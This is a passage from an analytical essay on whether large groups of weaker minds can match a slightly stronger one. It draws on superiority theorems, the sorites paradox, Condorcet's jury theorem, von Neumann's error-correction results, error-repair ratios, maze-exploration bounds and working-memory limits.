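Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that strong superiority can appear between the ends of a series without appearing between any two neighbours. Their simplest example, which they admit is artificial, has three objects worth 5, 3 and 2. Each extra copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before. Any number of 2s is therefore worth less than 4 (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so a single 5 is better than any number of them. But three 3s are worth 5.25, which is more than one 5, and three 2s are worth 3.5, which is more than one 3. These steps don't combine to make nine 2s better than one 5, because nine 2s are worth just under 4.

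This result requires the total to approach a limit, which diminishing returns alone don't guarantee. Suppose instead that the second copy of the 2 added half as much as the first, the third copy a third as much, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Each copy would still add less than the one before, but the total would grow without limit, and seven copies would beat the 5. Reaching a total of 20 would take 12,367 copies, and reaching 200 would take about 1.5 × 10^43. A team of agents with returns like these could reach any total with enough members, but the results of any team we could actually assemble might look just like those of a team facing a hard barrier.

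Ryberg's reasoning is correct for weak superiority. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first object in a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, then at least one object in the sequence is weakly superior to the next. They assume that we can rank any two collections of objects and that the ranking is transitive. The proof works like the two-line proof for team matching. Strong superiority implies weak superiority, so the same conclusion holds if the first object is strongly superior to the last. In the example, each object is weakly superior to the next. Two 5s are worth 7.5, while no number of 3s reaches 6, and two 3s are worth 4.5, while no number of 2s reaches 4.

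The authors could not agree on what follows from this and left the choice to the reader. One option is to conclude that small worsenings never add up to a radical one, in which case supposed superiorities such as Mill's may disappear when we think them through. The other is to accept that an object can be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better, so weak superiority is not a drastic difference. The bar example favours the second option, at least for agents, because the weak break between neighbours there is just a 10% difference in strength.

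The same mistake is easy to make in other subjects. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* discusses the argument that, because enough of each bad can outweigh the slightly worse one before it, enough of a very mild bad must be worse than any given amount of a terrible one. The conclusion doesn't follow, for the reason Arrhenius and Rabinowicz identified.

The comparison between goods and agents has limits. The theorem about weak superiority assumes that we can rank any two collections, but two teams may each be able to do something the other can't. A hundred children can watch a hundred doors at once, which one engineer can't, while the engineer may be able to design a bridge that the children can't. The proof about team matching still holds, because it only requires that one set of tasks lie inside another. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a version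 of their theorem that doesn't require every pair to be comparable. But a hard barrier in one direction doesn't make the stronger agent better at everything.

They also assume that every extra copy of a good thing makes the whole better, but a third lifter at a two-person bar adds nothing. The evidence differs too, because we can add members to a real team and see whether it does better, while whether a million mild pleasures have a limited total value is a matter of judgement.

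### Committees and taking turns

Ryberg would also have been right about strong superiority under an assumption that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Independence, which says that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Under Independence, if the first object in a sequence is strongly superior to the last, some object must be strongly superior to its neighbour. The proof replaces the objects one at a time with enough of the next kind down, so the number of objects multiplies at every step. A later discussion note, *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that a less demanding assumption is enough to remove the difference between the two kinds of superiority.

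Applied to agents, Independence would mean that a group able to do whatever one agent can do could also take that agent's place in any team. If groups of weaker agents could match each stronger agent, they could then also match a team of stronger agents, because we could replace its members one by one. Independence fails for lifters at a bar, because two weaker lifters can lift more than a stronger one but need two places, and the stronger one leaves only one free.

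A committee can more easily replace one person when people work by exchanging messages. Suppose a team of IQ 1000 systems communicates only in writing and has no deadline. A committee of IQ 999 systems could take over one member's role by reading each message, discussing it for as long as necessary and sending a single reply. If the replies were always as good as the member's would have been, the rest of the team would lose nothing. So the replacement works if single-agent matching covers roles of this kind as well as tasks that an agent does alone. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that AI systems can probably coordinate with much less effort than people, which would make such committees more practical.

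Unlimited time could also repair the chain. One mathematician might do the work of a team of fifty by doing each member's part in turn and keeping good notes. Grace made a similar point about a single fast mind. This doesn't work for tasks that need simultaneous effort, such as fifty children lifting a bar. But one copy of an AI system can exactly replace a team of copies that communicate only through text, because a copy that starts afresh with the messages and notes of the team's 37th member is in the same position as that member. If one agent can do everything that a team of its equals can, then T(y, m) is the same set as T(y, 1) for every m. Single-agent matching and team matching are then the same, so Carlsmith's steps chain together as he worded them.

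However, each step then becomes harder to believe, because the weaker agents lose their advantage in numbers. That advantage made it seem safe to assume that enough agents of IQ 100 could match one of IQ 101. But if the agent of IQ 101 can do everything that a crowd of its equals could do, the weaker agents have to match a crowd that is slightly better than they are. The bar example shows that this can be impossible even when the difference is small.

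Neither repair helps the mice, which can't write notes or send messages. The chain of generations from our mouse-like ancestors to Einstein therefore doesn't imply that mice could produce general relativity. The case of eight-year-olds is less clear. They can write to one another and keep notes, but one child playing fifty parts in turn would have to keep them all consistent, and a committee of children might not be able to answer as one older child would.

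The IQ 999 and IQ 1000 systems are only one step apart, so there are no steps to chain together, but the kind of matching still matters. If these systems were like the lifters, two IQ 999 systems could do anything that one IQ 1000 system could, but no number of IQ 999 systems could do everything that two IQ 1000 systems could. That limit would matter because anyone able to run one copy of the stronger system can probably run a second, or let the first work for twice as long.

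## Whether a very small difference can be decisive

Carlsmith asked whether a difference as small as epsilon could really matter so much. In the weightlifting example, it matters only because the bar has no room for a third lifter. But in other cases, some of which can be solved exactly, a slight difference between individuals separates groups that nearly always succeed from groups that nearly always fail. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought the question did not deserve that much effort, because it repeated an ancient fallacy.

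### Grains and heaps

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap either. This argument is called the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. The usual candidate for its inventor is Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. In a version from *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff 1997), a man who weighs 100 pounds is thin, and a thin man who gains an ounce is still thin, so the man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds.

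The paradox needs a series in which neighbours differ very little, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. It also needs the assumption that such a small difference can never decide whether the word applies. Philosophers, following Crispin Wright, call this assumption tolerance. Carlsmith's argument has the same structure, with IQ points in place of grains, and the commenter called it a sorites fallacy.

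Graff notes that giving up tolerance does not by itself solve the paradox. We would still want to know what happens at the point where the word stops applying, and why no such point seemed possible. The three main replies have different implications for a barrier that nobody can locate.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a vague word like "heap" has a sharp boundary that we can't find. On his view, an exact number of grains is the fewest that make a heap. People's use of the word fixes that number, but nobody could survey all of that use or work out how it does so. Knowledge also needs a margin for error. If I call a pile a heap and a pile one grain smaller isn't one, I was right only by luck, so I didn't know it was a heap. If barriers between minds are like this, failing to name the level where one lies is no evidence against it. Critics find such boundaries hard to believe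 in, and *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* (Collins) rejects Williamson's argument that vague words have them.

Supervaluation, which Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe have defended, counts a sentence containing a vague word as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making that word precise. Every precise definition of "heap" puts the cut-off somewhere, so it is true that there is a cut-off. But the definitions put it in different places, so it is not true of any particular number that the cut-off is there. Someone could likewise say that one of Carlsmith's 900 steps fails while denying that any particular step does. The drawback is that this allows a strange kind of existence claim, one that is true without a single true example.

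The third reply is that truth comes in degrees. Suppose the sentence "enough agents of IQ 100 can match an agent of this level" is completely true at level 100, and its degree of truth falls by 1/900 with each point until it is completely false at 1000. On a standard rule for such logics, each of Carlsmith's steps is then 899/900 true. Anyone would accept each step alone, but together they lead from a truth to a falsehood. The barrier would be gradual, with no sharp edge. Collins thinks an approach like this may solve the problem, but its defenders have to explain where the numbers come from, since it is hard to say what would make a sentence 0.73 true and not 0.74.

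Under all three replies, heaps exist even though nobody can say which grain makes the difference. So the commenter was right on one point. Asking "at which level exactly?" is a weak objection to hard barriers, because it would count just as heavily against heaps.

Calling the whole argument a fallacy goes too far, however. The word "heap" has no agreed minimum, but we can make "able to do the task" as precise as we like, for example by requiring a team to prove at least 19 of 20 set theorems. Some number of agents at a given level can then do this or no number can, so any cut-off on the ladder is exact, whichever theory of vagueness is correct. And plenty of arguments with the same outline are sound. Someone who can get from each stair to the next can climb the whole staircase. Carlsmith's steps are claims about what groups of minds can do, so their truth depends on how groups work, and the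 meaning of a word can't settle it. (As he worded them, they also fail to chain together, but that has nothing to do with heaps.)

He asks whether there is any process in which a slight change in the individuals reverses what the group can do.

### A vote at 51%

The best-known example is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards one as the group grows, and if it is below one half, the probability falls towards zero.

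| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

It would take a long test to tell one of the better voters from one of the worse. Yet a group of 10,001 of the better voters reaches the right answer about 98% of the time, while a group of 10,001 of the worse ones does so only about 2% of the time. Adding more of the worse voters makes their group even less likely to be right. A smaller gap has the same effect in a larger group, so the difference that decides the outcome can be arbitrarily small. For example, with voters who are right 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, about a million are enough to produce the same 98% and 2%.

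This is a barrier only to adopting the majority's answer, though. If the worse voters found out that they were right only 49% of the time, they could take a vote and adopt the opposite answer, which would be right 98% of the time. They could find this out by testing themselves on questions with known answers. Their votes contain as much information as the better group's, but they can't use it without knowing that they are wrong more often than right.

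The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that voters err independently, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists influences that can push many voters the same way even if they never communicate, including shared witness reports, a common language or method, and heat or noise in the room. If one juror is wrong because a witness lied convincingly, the others are probably wrong too.

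The performance of a huge group is only "as good as the facts", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the evidence is helpful in 55% of cases and misleading in the rest, and that each voter is right 60% of the time when it is helpful and 40% of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 51% of the time overall. But a group of 10,001 gets nearly every helpful case right and nearly every misleading case wrong, so it is right about 55% of the time, and a group of ten billion would do no better.

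If we swap the 55% and the 45%, each voter is right 49% of the time and the large group 45%. So shared errors shrink the contrast between the two groups from 98% against 2% to 55% against 45%. They also limit what adding voters can achieve, and this limit doesn't depend on the threshold. A million copies of one AI system, all with the same training, could share errors in much the same way as a jury that has heard a single lying witness.

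### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Condorcet assumed that somebody would count the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could work reliably if every part of it, including the parts that correct errors, sometimes failed at random.

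His simplest corrector is a "majority organ", a component with three inputs that passes on whatever signal at least two of them carry. Build three copies of a machine and feed their outputs into one of these. Let η be the chance that each copy is wrong, independently of the others, and let ε be the chance that the majority organ itself malfunctions and gives the opposite of what it should. The chance that at least two of the copies are wrong is 3η² − 2η³, so the chance that the final output is wrong is

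ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

This step can be repeated many times, with the improved machine from each round used as the copy in the next. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles at a steady level under 50%. With components that fail 8% of the time, it settles at roughly 10%. At 16% it settles at about 38%, which is poor, but most of a large number of such outputs would still be right. At 17%, just above 1/6, each round adds more error than it removes, until the output is no better than a coin toss.

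A difference of one percentage point therefore determines whether any of the message survives. But the steady error rises smoothly towards 50% as ε approaches 1/6, so components just below the limit preserve very little.

Keeping a message intact is easier than computing with it. When a component combines three different pieces of information, it can't take a majority vote among them, and the errors in its inputs add up. A useful machine therefore has to alternate between computing and correcting. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) identifies this alternation as the hallmark of von Neumann's construction. His first complete design worked only if components failed less than 0.73% of the time, and the number of components roughly tripled with each additional step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps, which he thought quite ordinary,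 would need about 2 × 10^76 components, far too many to be practical.

His second design needed far fewer components. It sends each message along a bundle of wires and reads it as a yes if at least 93% of them are active and as a no if at most 7% are. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, a unit of the machine malfunctions about 3% of the time if the bundles have 1,000 wires, and about three times in ten billion if they have 10,000. But if the components fail 1.07% of the time or more, the risk stays above a fixed minimum "no matter how large a bundle size" the designer chooses. This is a hard barrier, because adding wires can achieve almost any reliability only if the components' failure rate is below that limit.

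The barrier came from the design, though, and others later found better designs. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) reviews the exact limits for machines in which each component sends its output to only one other. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller first proved that the limit is 1/6 with three inputs per component, which is about 23 times von Neumann's 0.73%. William Evans and Leonard Schulman found a formula for every odd number of inputs, which gives about 23% for five. Unger settled the case of two inputs, where the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856%. Components that fail exactly that often are already too unreliable.

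If components may send their outputs to several others, the exact limit is harder to find. Unger conjectured that his figure would still hold. For components with three inputs, a more general bound by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation at error rates above about 21%. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) compares this bound with the error rate of 1/6 at which von Neumann's majority organ fails.

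The error rate beyond which no number of components can compute reliably is far higher than 0.73%, and von Neumann wrote that his figure had no absolute significance. But claims about what weaker minds can't do often rest on having seen one way of organising them fail. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Real brains work despite their less reliable neurons, so they presumably do something cleverer than his designs did.

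The exact limits don't rule out every task either. Unger proved that above the limit, a machine can reliably compute only functions that depend on a restricted number of inputs. Each step, on average, slightly weakens the influence of any particular input on the output. Some of that influence survives a short calculation, but a problem with enough inputs needs some long chains of steps, and over those it fades away. Slightly worse components could therefore be adequate for small problems but useless for large ones, no matter how many components are used.

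Unlike these components, weaker people and AI systems can count votes more reliably than they can solve the problem. Von Neumann's majority organ is as unreliable as the rest of the machine, but an eight-year-old who gets 30% of long divisions wrong can still see which two of three answers agree. If the counting is perfect, the limit on each agent's error rate rises from 1/6 to Condorcet's 1/2.

However, von Neumann assumed that components fail independently and at a constant rate, and he called the constant rate unrealistic. He also warned that a machine that feeds its outputs back into the same components may retain and repeat its mistakes, unless something keeps shuffling the wires. A committee that keeps relying on its own earlier conclusions runs a similar risk.

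### Repairs that cause new errors

Thinking rarely consists of yes-or-no signals, so we may want a model closer to how people work on long tasks. Carlsmith mentions one in a footnote and credits it to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. In this model, the threshold is the point where an agent's thinking is so unreliable that the agent makes errors faster than it can find and remove them.

An eight-year-old going through a hospital's accounts might correct a wrong entry but forget to change the total at the foot of the page, then copy another figure into the wrong column. She would have removed one error and made two. An accountant doing the same job would make a new error only occasionally.

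Carlsmith gives no formula, but the idea is easy to express as one. Let b be the repair ratio, the average number of new errors an agent makes in correcting one old error. Removing one error takes one repair, then b more for the errors which that repair caused, then b² for the errors those caused, and so on. If b is below 1, the average total is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b).

This is the same sum as for Turing's ideas, except that here the aim is for the chain to die out. An agent with a repair ratio of 0.9 needs 10 repairs on average to remove an error and all the errors that follow from it, and one with a ratio of 0.99 needs 100. If the ratio is above 1, the expected number of errors grows with every round of repairs. At 1.1, a draft with 100 errors has on average about 260 after ten rounds and nearly 12,000 after fifty.

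Even an agent with a ratio of 1.1 will sometimes be lucky and make several clean repairs in a row. Its odds of removing every error depend on how the number of new errors varies from one repair to the next. A natural choice for this variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent accidents that happen at a steady average rate. The chance q that a single error and all its consequences eventually disappear then satisfies q = e^(b(q − 1)). For b = 1.1, the relevant solution is about 0.824, or 82%. A draft with 100 errors becomes clean only if all 100 errors and their consequences disappear, and the chance of that is 0.824^100, or about 4 in a billion.

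| Repair ratio | Chance of clearing 100 errors | Chance of clearing 1,000 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | certain, after 1,000 repairs on average | certain, after 10,000 repairs on average |
| 0.99 | certain, after 10,000 repairs on average | certain, after 100,000 repairs on average |
| 1.01 | about 14% | about 2 in a billion |
| 1.1 | about 4 in a billion | about 1 in 10^84 |

Even with a four-in-a-billion chance of success per attempt, the agents can eventually succeed if they have a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, and may start again from the original draft as often as they like. They can abandon any attempt in which the errors have doubled, since it will almost certainly fail. On average, they will need about 260 million attempts to produce a clean draft, which the checker will then pass. Blind search would take vastly more attempts, so this method doesn't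 count as an excluded shortcut. The apparent hard barrier is therefore a matter of having enough time and computing power, which might not be very hard to supply for agents that people can copy by the million.

With 1,000 errors, the same agents would need about 10^84 attempts, more than anyone will ever make. But with a ratio of 1.01 and only 100 errors, about seven attempts would be enough. So with a perfect checker, the difference between ratios of 0.99 and 1.01, on either side of the threshold, is decisive only when the work is long.

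If the checker wrongly passes one bad draft in a million, then over 260 million attempts it will pass about 260 bad drafts for every good one, and the agents won't be able to tell which is which. Retrying can't make the result more trustworthy than the check used to accept it. If the weaker agents are as unreliable at recognising a correct answer as they are at producing one, retrying won't get them past the barrier.

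A group can change b, which the argument so far has treated as a fixed property of an agent. Suppose a second child checks each repair before it goes into the accounts and catches only 10% of the new errors. A ratio of 1.1 then falls to 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. A third child who independently catches 10% of the remaining errors lowers it to 0.89. If every reviewer has some chance of noticing every mistake, and they miss mistakes independently, then enough reviewers will bring any ratio below 1, provided that they don't spoil good repairs with false alarms.

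So the model gives a hard barrier only if the weaker agents also share a blind spot. If each repair causes an average of 1.2 errors that none of the children can recognise until later, no number of reviewers will bring the ratio below 1.2. Shared errors also set the limit for Condorcet's voters.

Having more agents helps in a different way against errors that arise on their own. Gács (1986) points out that information stored during a long computation decays unless something actively maintains it, and that reliable computation with unreliable parts requires a great deal of parallel work. People's notes decay too, because people misfile pages and forget what abbreviations meant. Suppose 0.2 new errors of this kind appear in the time one repair takes. A lone agent with a repair ratio of 0.9 then gains 1.1 errors for each one it removes, and falls behind. Ten agents make ten repairs in the same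 time, so decay adds only 0.02 errors per repair, and the resulting ratio of 0.92 lets them finish. A lone agent would never catch up even with unlimited time, so more time can't substitute for more agents here.

Carlsmith observes that minds just above the threshold might still be extremely inefficient, because they would spend so much effort correcting errors. This makes it much less strange that a tiny difference, Carlsmith's epsilon, could be decisive. Suppose the IQ 1000 system makes 1% fewer new errors per repair than the IQ 999 system on every task, and the ratio of new errors to repairs rises with difficulty for both. On some tasks, the weaker system's ratio will be 1 or slightly more, while the stronger system's will be slightly less than 1. But on all of those tasks the stronger system's ratio is at least 0.99, so it needs at least 100 repairs for every error. The only tasks that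 separate the two systems, if each works alone, are therefore ones the stronger system can barely do.

The gap in repair ratios between eight-year-olds and adults may be wide enough to matter for ordinary work. A child with a ratio of 1.5 on a set of accounts would be hopeless at a job that an accountant with a ratio of 0.1 finds routine. Whether a school full of such children could do it would depend on how much their blind spots overlap. The model is of little use for mice, because it assumes that the agent can tell errors from correct work, and a mouse can't do that with a page of physics.

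### Whether minds lie on one line

Asking whether a tiny difference can be decisive assumes that some minds on either side of the threshold differ only slightly. Carlsmith's ladder includes such minds because it gives every mind a number, so any two are a finite number of small steps apart. But we don't have to measure minds with ordinary numbers.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the mathematician Alexander uses a different scale, the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After all the finite numbers comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω · 2 and beyond. A computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and one that prints the second program stands for 2. Continuing this way never gets past the finite numbers.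 To reach ω, one has to notice the pattern and write a single program that prints all of these programs in turn. Reaching ω² and beyond requires noticing patterns among the patterns.

Alexander defines an agent's level of intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all those the agent can recognise from their codes. He then considers an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last. If we measure intelligence in real numbers and each agent scores at least one point more than the one before, the series must eventually overtake any other agent. Alexander argues that this reflects the properties of the real numbers and has nothing to do with intelligence. He imagines a master-agent that spends eternity designing better and better sub-agents, all less intelligent than itself. This is possible on the ordinal scale, because 1, 2, 3 and so on never reach ω, the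 first infinite ordinal.

Carlsmith asks what an agent at level X can do that agents just below X can't. On such a scale, this question doesn't apply at ω, because no level is just below it. Every lower level is finite, and infinitely many others lie between it and ω. A hard barrier there would separate an agent at ω from all agents below it without making any small difference decisive.

Ordinals can remove the decisive step from an imagined scale of ability, but not from the history of real animals, because a finite number of generations connects Einstein to his small mammalian ancestors. If he stood at or above ω on such a scale and they stood below it, some animal in the line must have been at an infinite level while its parent was at a finite one. The child would have been very like its parent in its genes and its brain, yet infinitely many levels above it. The roughly 3,650 days between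 a person's eighth birthday and eighteenth raise the same difficulty.

Alexander's measure also doesn't describe real minds. His agents know every logical consequence of what they know, and do nothing but state facts forever. Any agent that knows another's complete code, and knows that everything the other asserts is true, automatically ranks above it. The engineers of an IQ 1000 system might therefore outrank it by definition, which isn't what anyone means by intelligence. He discusses collaboration only in the design of new agents. Two agents might jointly create a third more intelligent than either, if each kept its part of the code secret from the other. He doesn't ask what a team could do without building such an agent. The measure is useful as a counterexample because it shows that people who use IQ points make a substantial assumption, that of finitely many small steps, without noticing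 it.

Alexander also grants that intelligence is probably not a single dimension, and that two agents may each be more intelligent than the other in certain ways. Even on his own scale, an agent at a higher level need not know everything that a lower one knows. A related problem arises in the Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, which places a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein on one line. A rough measure of intelligence based on brain size relative to body size gives about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Whether the step from chimpanzees to humans is bigger than the step from mice to chimpanzees depends on how we compare these scores. It is bigger if we subtract them (5 points against 2) but smaller if we divide them (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5).

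The blog's other example is the self-driving car, which at the time had faster reactions than any human driver but coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. Its average performance fell within the human range, but that average would have been a poor guide to how it would drive on a frozen road. Similarly, our IQ 999 system might be slightly better than the IQ 1000 system at nine abilities and far worse at a tenth. If a task required only that tenth ability, the decisive difference would be large even though the two systems' scores differ by one point.

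## Where a threshold might lie

A small difference in ability can create a hard barrier only if a task depends on something that neither additional weaker agents nor the paper and books they are allowed to use can supply. People have suggested several candidates, including memory and the ability to learn from others.

### Memory

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that there is no hard cut-off in what less intelligent people can learn, only a lower chance of learning it in a given time. The commenter made an exception for memory, because nobody can master a subject too large for them to store, however long they study.

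The researcher Carl Shulman described a related limit in a podcast interview in June 2023. He said that people at some levels of ability can't learn a field at all, because they forget its skills faster than they pick them up. Suppose someone learns 20 facts a day and forgets 1% of what they know each day. They make quick progress at first, but the more they know, the more they forget, and at 2,000 facts the losses would cancel the gains. If a field requires knowing 2,000 facts at once, this person will approach that number but never reach it. Someone who learns 1% faster, at 20.2 facts a day, has a ceiling of 2,020 and will reach 2,000 in about 460 days.

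Shulman denied that Einstein could do something that no one in a group ten or a hundred times as large could do. He thought the ability to make a discovery early, from little evidence, falls off steeply in mathematics and theoretical physics, but that other people would have found general relativity later, once the data had become overwhelming. On this view, most physicists would need more time and evidence than Einstein did, and a hard barrier, if there is one, lies at a much lower level of ability.

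The limit of 2,000 facts applies to one person. Two people who learn different facts can know 4,000 between them, so adding people helps unless the work needs all the facts in the same place. Notes help even more. Without them, a mind with a fixed memory gains little from unlimited time. A mind that can store m bits has only 2^m possible states. If it gets no new information and always does the same thing in the same state, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Paper removes this limit, which is why Turing gave his machine an endless tape along with a short list of rules.

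Storage is not a threshold for anyone who can read and write, but the ability to use stored notes could still be one. A reader has to find the right page and understand it before forgetting why they wanted it. Mice fail because they can't write at all. An eight-year-old can write, but a child who has to search a million pages written by other children may be little better off than one with no notes.

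### Teams in a maze

Mathematicians have worked out almost exactly how far adding more agents can make up for each agent's limited memory when exploring an unfamiliar maze. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) treats a maze as a network of junctions joined by passages. The junctions have no names, but the exits from each one are numbered. An agent has a fixed number of internal states, which are its entire memory. At each step it sees how many exits the junction has, which one it came in by, and the states of any other agents there. Fixed rules then determine its next state and move. The team succeeds if its members together visit every junction.

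Earlier work showed that no single agent with finite memory can explore every maze on a flat grid with compass directions, but two such agents can. Rollik proved in 1980 that for every finite team of finite-memory agents, there is a "trap", a network without compass directions that the team can't fully explore.

Disser and colleagues build their traps from sections of maze that a small group can't cross. If every passage contains a section that stops any group smaller than the whole team, the agents have to stay close together to get anywhere. Agents that stay close together have a limited number of combinations of states and relative positions, so they soon start to repeat a pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can design a maze in which it never leads to the far side.

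This may sound like a hard barrier, but the order of the words matters:

- For every team, there is a maze that it can't explore.
- There is a maze that no team can explore.

Rollik proved the first statement. A hard barrier to exploring a particular maze would require the second, which doesn't follow. (For every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.)

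The second statement is false. Disser and colleagues show that about log log n agents, each with the same small fixed memory, can explore any maze with n junctions. This number grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 4 for a maze with 65,536 junctions, 5 for one with 4.3 billion, and about 8 for one with as many junctions as there are atoms in the observable universe. The actual number of agents is larger by some constant factor, but squaring the number of junctions still adds only a few agents. A single agent can explore the maze if it has about log n bits of memory.

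Such a small team is enough because an agent's position also stores information. Leaving an agent at a chosen junction out of 1,000 stores about 10 bits, which its teammates can read by finding it. The team first explores a small area and uses positions along its route as extra memory. With that memory it can explore a larger area, which provides still more memory. Most of the members don't need to compute anything, since one agent that can drop and pick up a few pebbles does as well, apart from a constant factor.

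A barrier reappears if the task is to explore mazes of every size. One agent with an unlimited supply of paper can do this, but no team chosen in advance can. If the team can call in new members as it goes, this barrier disappears too, because the method works without knowing the maze's size.

Anyone who says that no number of weaker minds could do something should therefore say whether the number has to be fixed before anyone sees the problem. For any class of eight-year-olds, for example, there is presumably a bridge too complicated for that class to design, but it doesn't follow that some bridge is too complicated for every class, however large.

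Two assumptions limit how far the maze results apply to minds. First, the agents follow fixed rules. An agent that chooses its exits at random needs no memory to visit every junction, and will very probably do so within about n^5 log n steps, although it won't know when it has finished. Second, the agents can walk both ways along the passages. If the passages are one-way, pebbles are much less useful because an agent can't turn back to look at them. A single agent then needs memory at least proportional to the number of junctions, even with about as many pebbles as junctions.

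### What one mind must hold at once

The commenter with the weightlifting example suggested that people can notice a connection between two ideas only when one person has both in mind. If so, a hard problem can't be divided very far. The people working on its parts need to understand much of the same material, or they need a manager who understands the parts well enough to separate them.

This makes extra people less useful, but they can still help. Suppose the solution to a problem combines two out of 10,000 known ideas, and anyone who considers the right two together will see it. There are about 50 million pairs. At a minute each, 1,000 people working full time could go through them all in about five months. If the solution combines four ideas, there are about 4 × 10^14 sets to try, and the only barrier is time, since the same 1,000 people would need roughly 3.5 million years. But if it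 combines five ideas and nobody can think about more than four at once, no way of dividing up the sets will help.

Psychologists have tried to measure how many things a person can consider together. Halford and colleagues (2005) did this in *How many variables can humans process?* using graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when fertiliser helps wheat more in wet soil than in dry soil. In a three-way interaction, that difference between wet and dry soil depends on a third variable, such as the variety of wheat. The researchers chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together, which makes the problem hard to break into easier ones.

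According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, the participants were 30 academics who had to complete written descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell. The result fits with Nelson Cowan's review *The Magical Mystery Four*, which puts the central memory store of young adults at 3 to 5 meaningful items, varying between individuals.

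Children seem to have a lower limit. In the theory that Halford and Phillips developed with William Wilson, children can typically relate three things at once from about the age of five, but four only from about eleven. If so, most adults could do a task that really required relating four things at once, but no number of eight-year-olds working together could. Mice can't take tests of this kind, but they are unlikely to do better than children.

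One objection is that people routinely deal with far more than four things by grouping them. In an example from the blog post *How many variables can we track?*, a baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step, which leaves room to think about the rest of the recipe. A physicist does the same with a symbol that stands for a page of equations.

Grouping hides whatever is inside the group. If a cake fails because of how the sugar reacts with the lemon, a baker who thinks only about "the creamed mixture" will miss the cause. Someone also has to find the right groups, and that might require seeing all the parts together. Halford similarly argued that workers with too much to consider may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, and then make the wrong decision.

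Notation can sometimes avoid the problem. If each of five variables has two possible values, the graph of a five-way interaction has 32 bars. Subtracting the bars in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives 8, and so on until one number remains, which measures the interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. A class of eight-year-olds could therefore answer a question that the academics could not when they had to judge by eye. The children would still need to realise that repeated subtraction was the right method, and they might not be able to say what the answer meant.

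The limit of about four items therefore applies to unaided thought, but it is a poor guide to what people can do with pencil and paper. It also isn't very sharp, because performance gets worse before it collapses. To show that it creates a hard barrier, someone would have to find a task that no way of grouping items and no notation could make manageable. If such tasks were common, we might also expect hard barriers between ordinary adults, since some can hold five items in mind and others only three.

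### A general ability to explain

David Deutsch, whom Chomsky was answering in his Vatican lecture, believes that people have already passed the only threshold that matters and can explain anything that can be explained. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes several "jumps to universality", in which a small improvement turns a limited system into one with unlimited scope. In the nineteenth century, for example, Charles Babbage designed a machine to calculate mathematical tables, then realised that he could control it with punched cards. If it could also punch its own new cards and choose which card to read next, it could carry out any computation.

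*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay about AI risk, similarly argues that some systems may be too complex to fit in a human brain, but that people can model them with pen and paper, so the limitation is one of quantity.

If this is right, the threshold lies somewhere between apes and humans. Mice are below it, competent adults are above it, and no hard barrier separates adults from an AI of IQ 1000. Eight-year-olds are harder to place. They ask for explanations and invent their own, which suggests they are above the threshold too, but it isn't clear that they could keep criticising and improving a theory for as long as necessary.

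The speed of human progress gives the idea some support. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* recounts that humans became much more capable only a few million years after their ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which is very quick by earlier standards. Deutsch argues that since humans have the crucial ability and apes don't, the instructions for it must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA.

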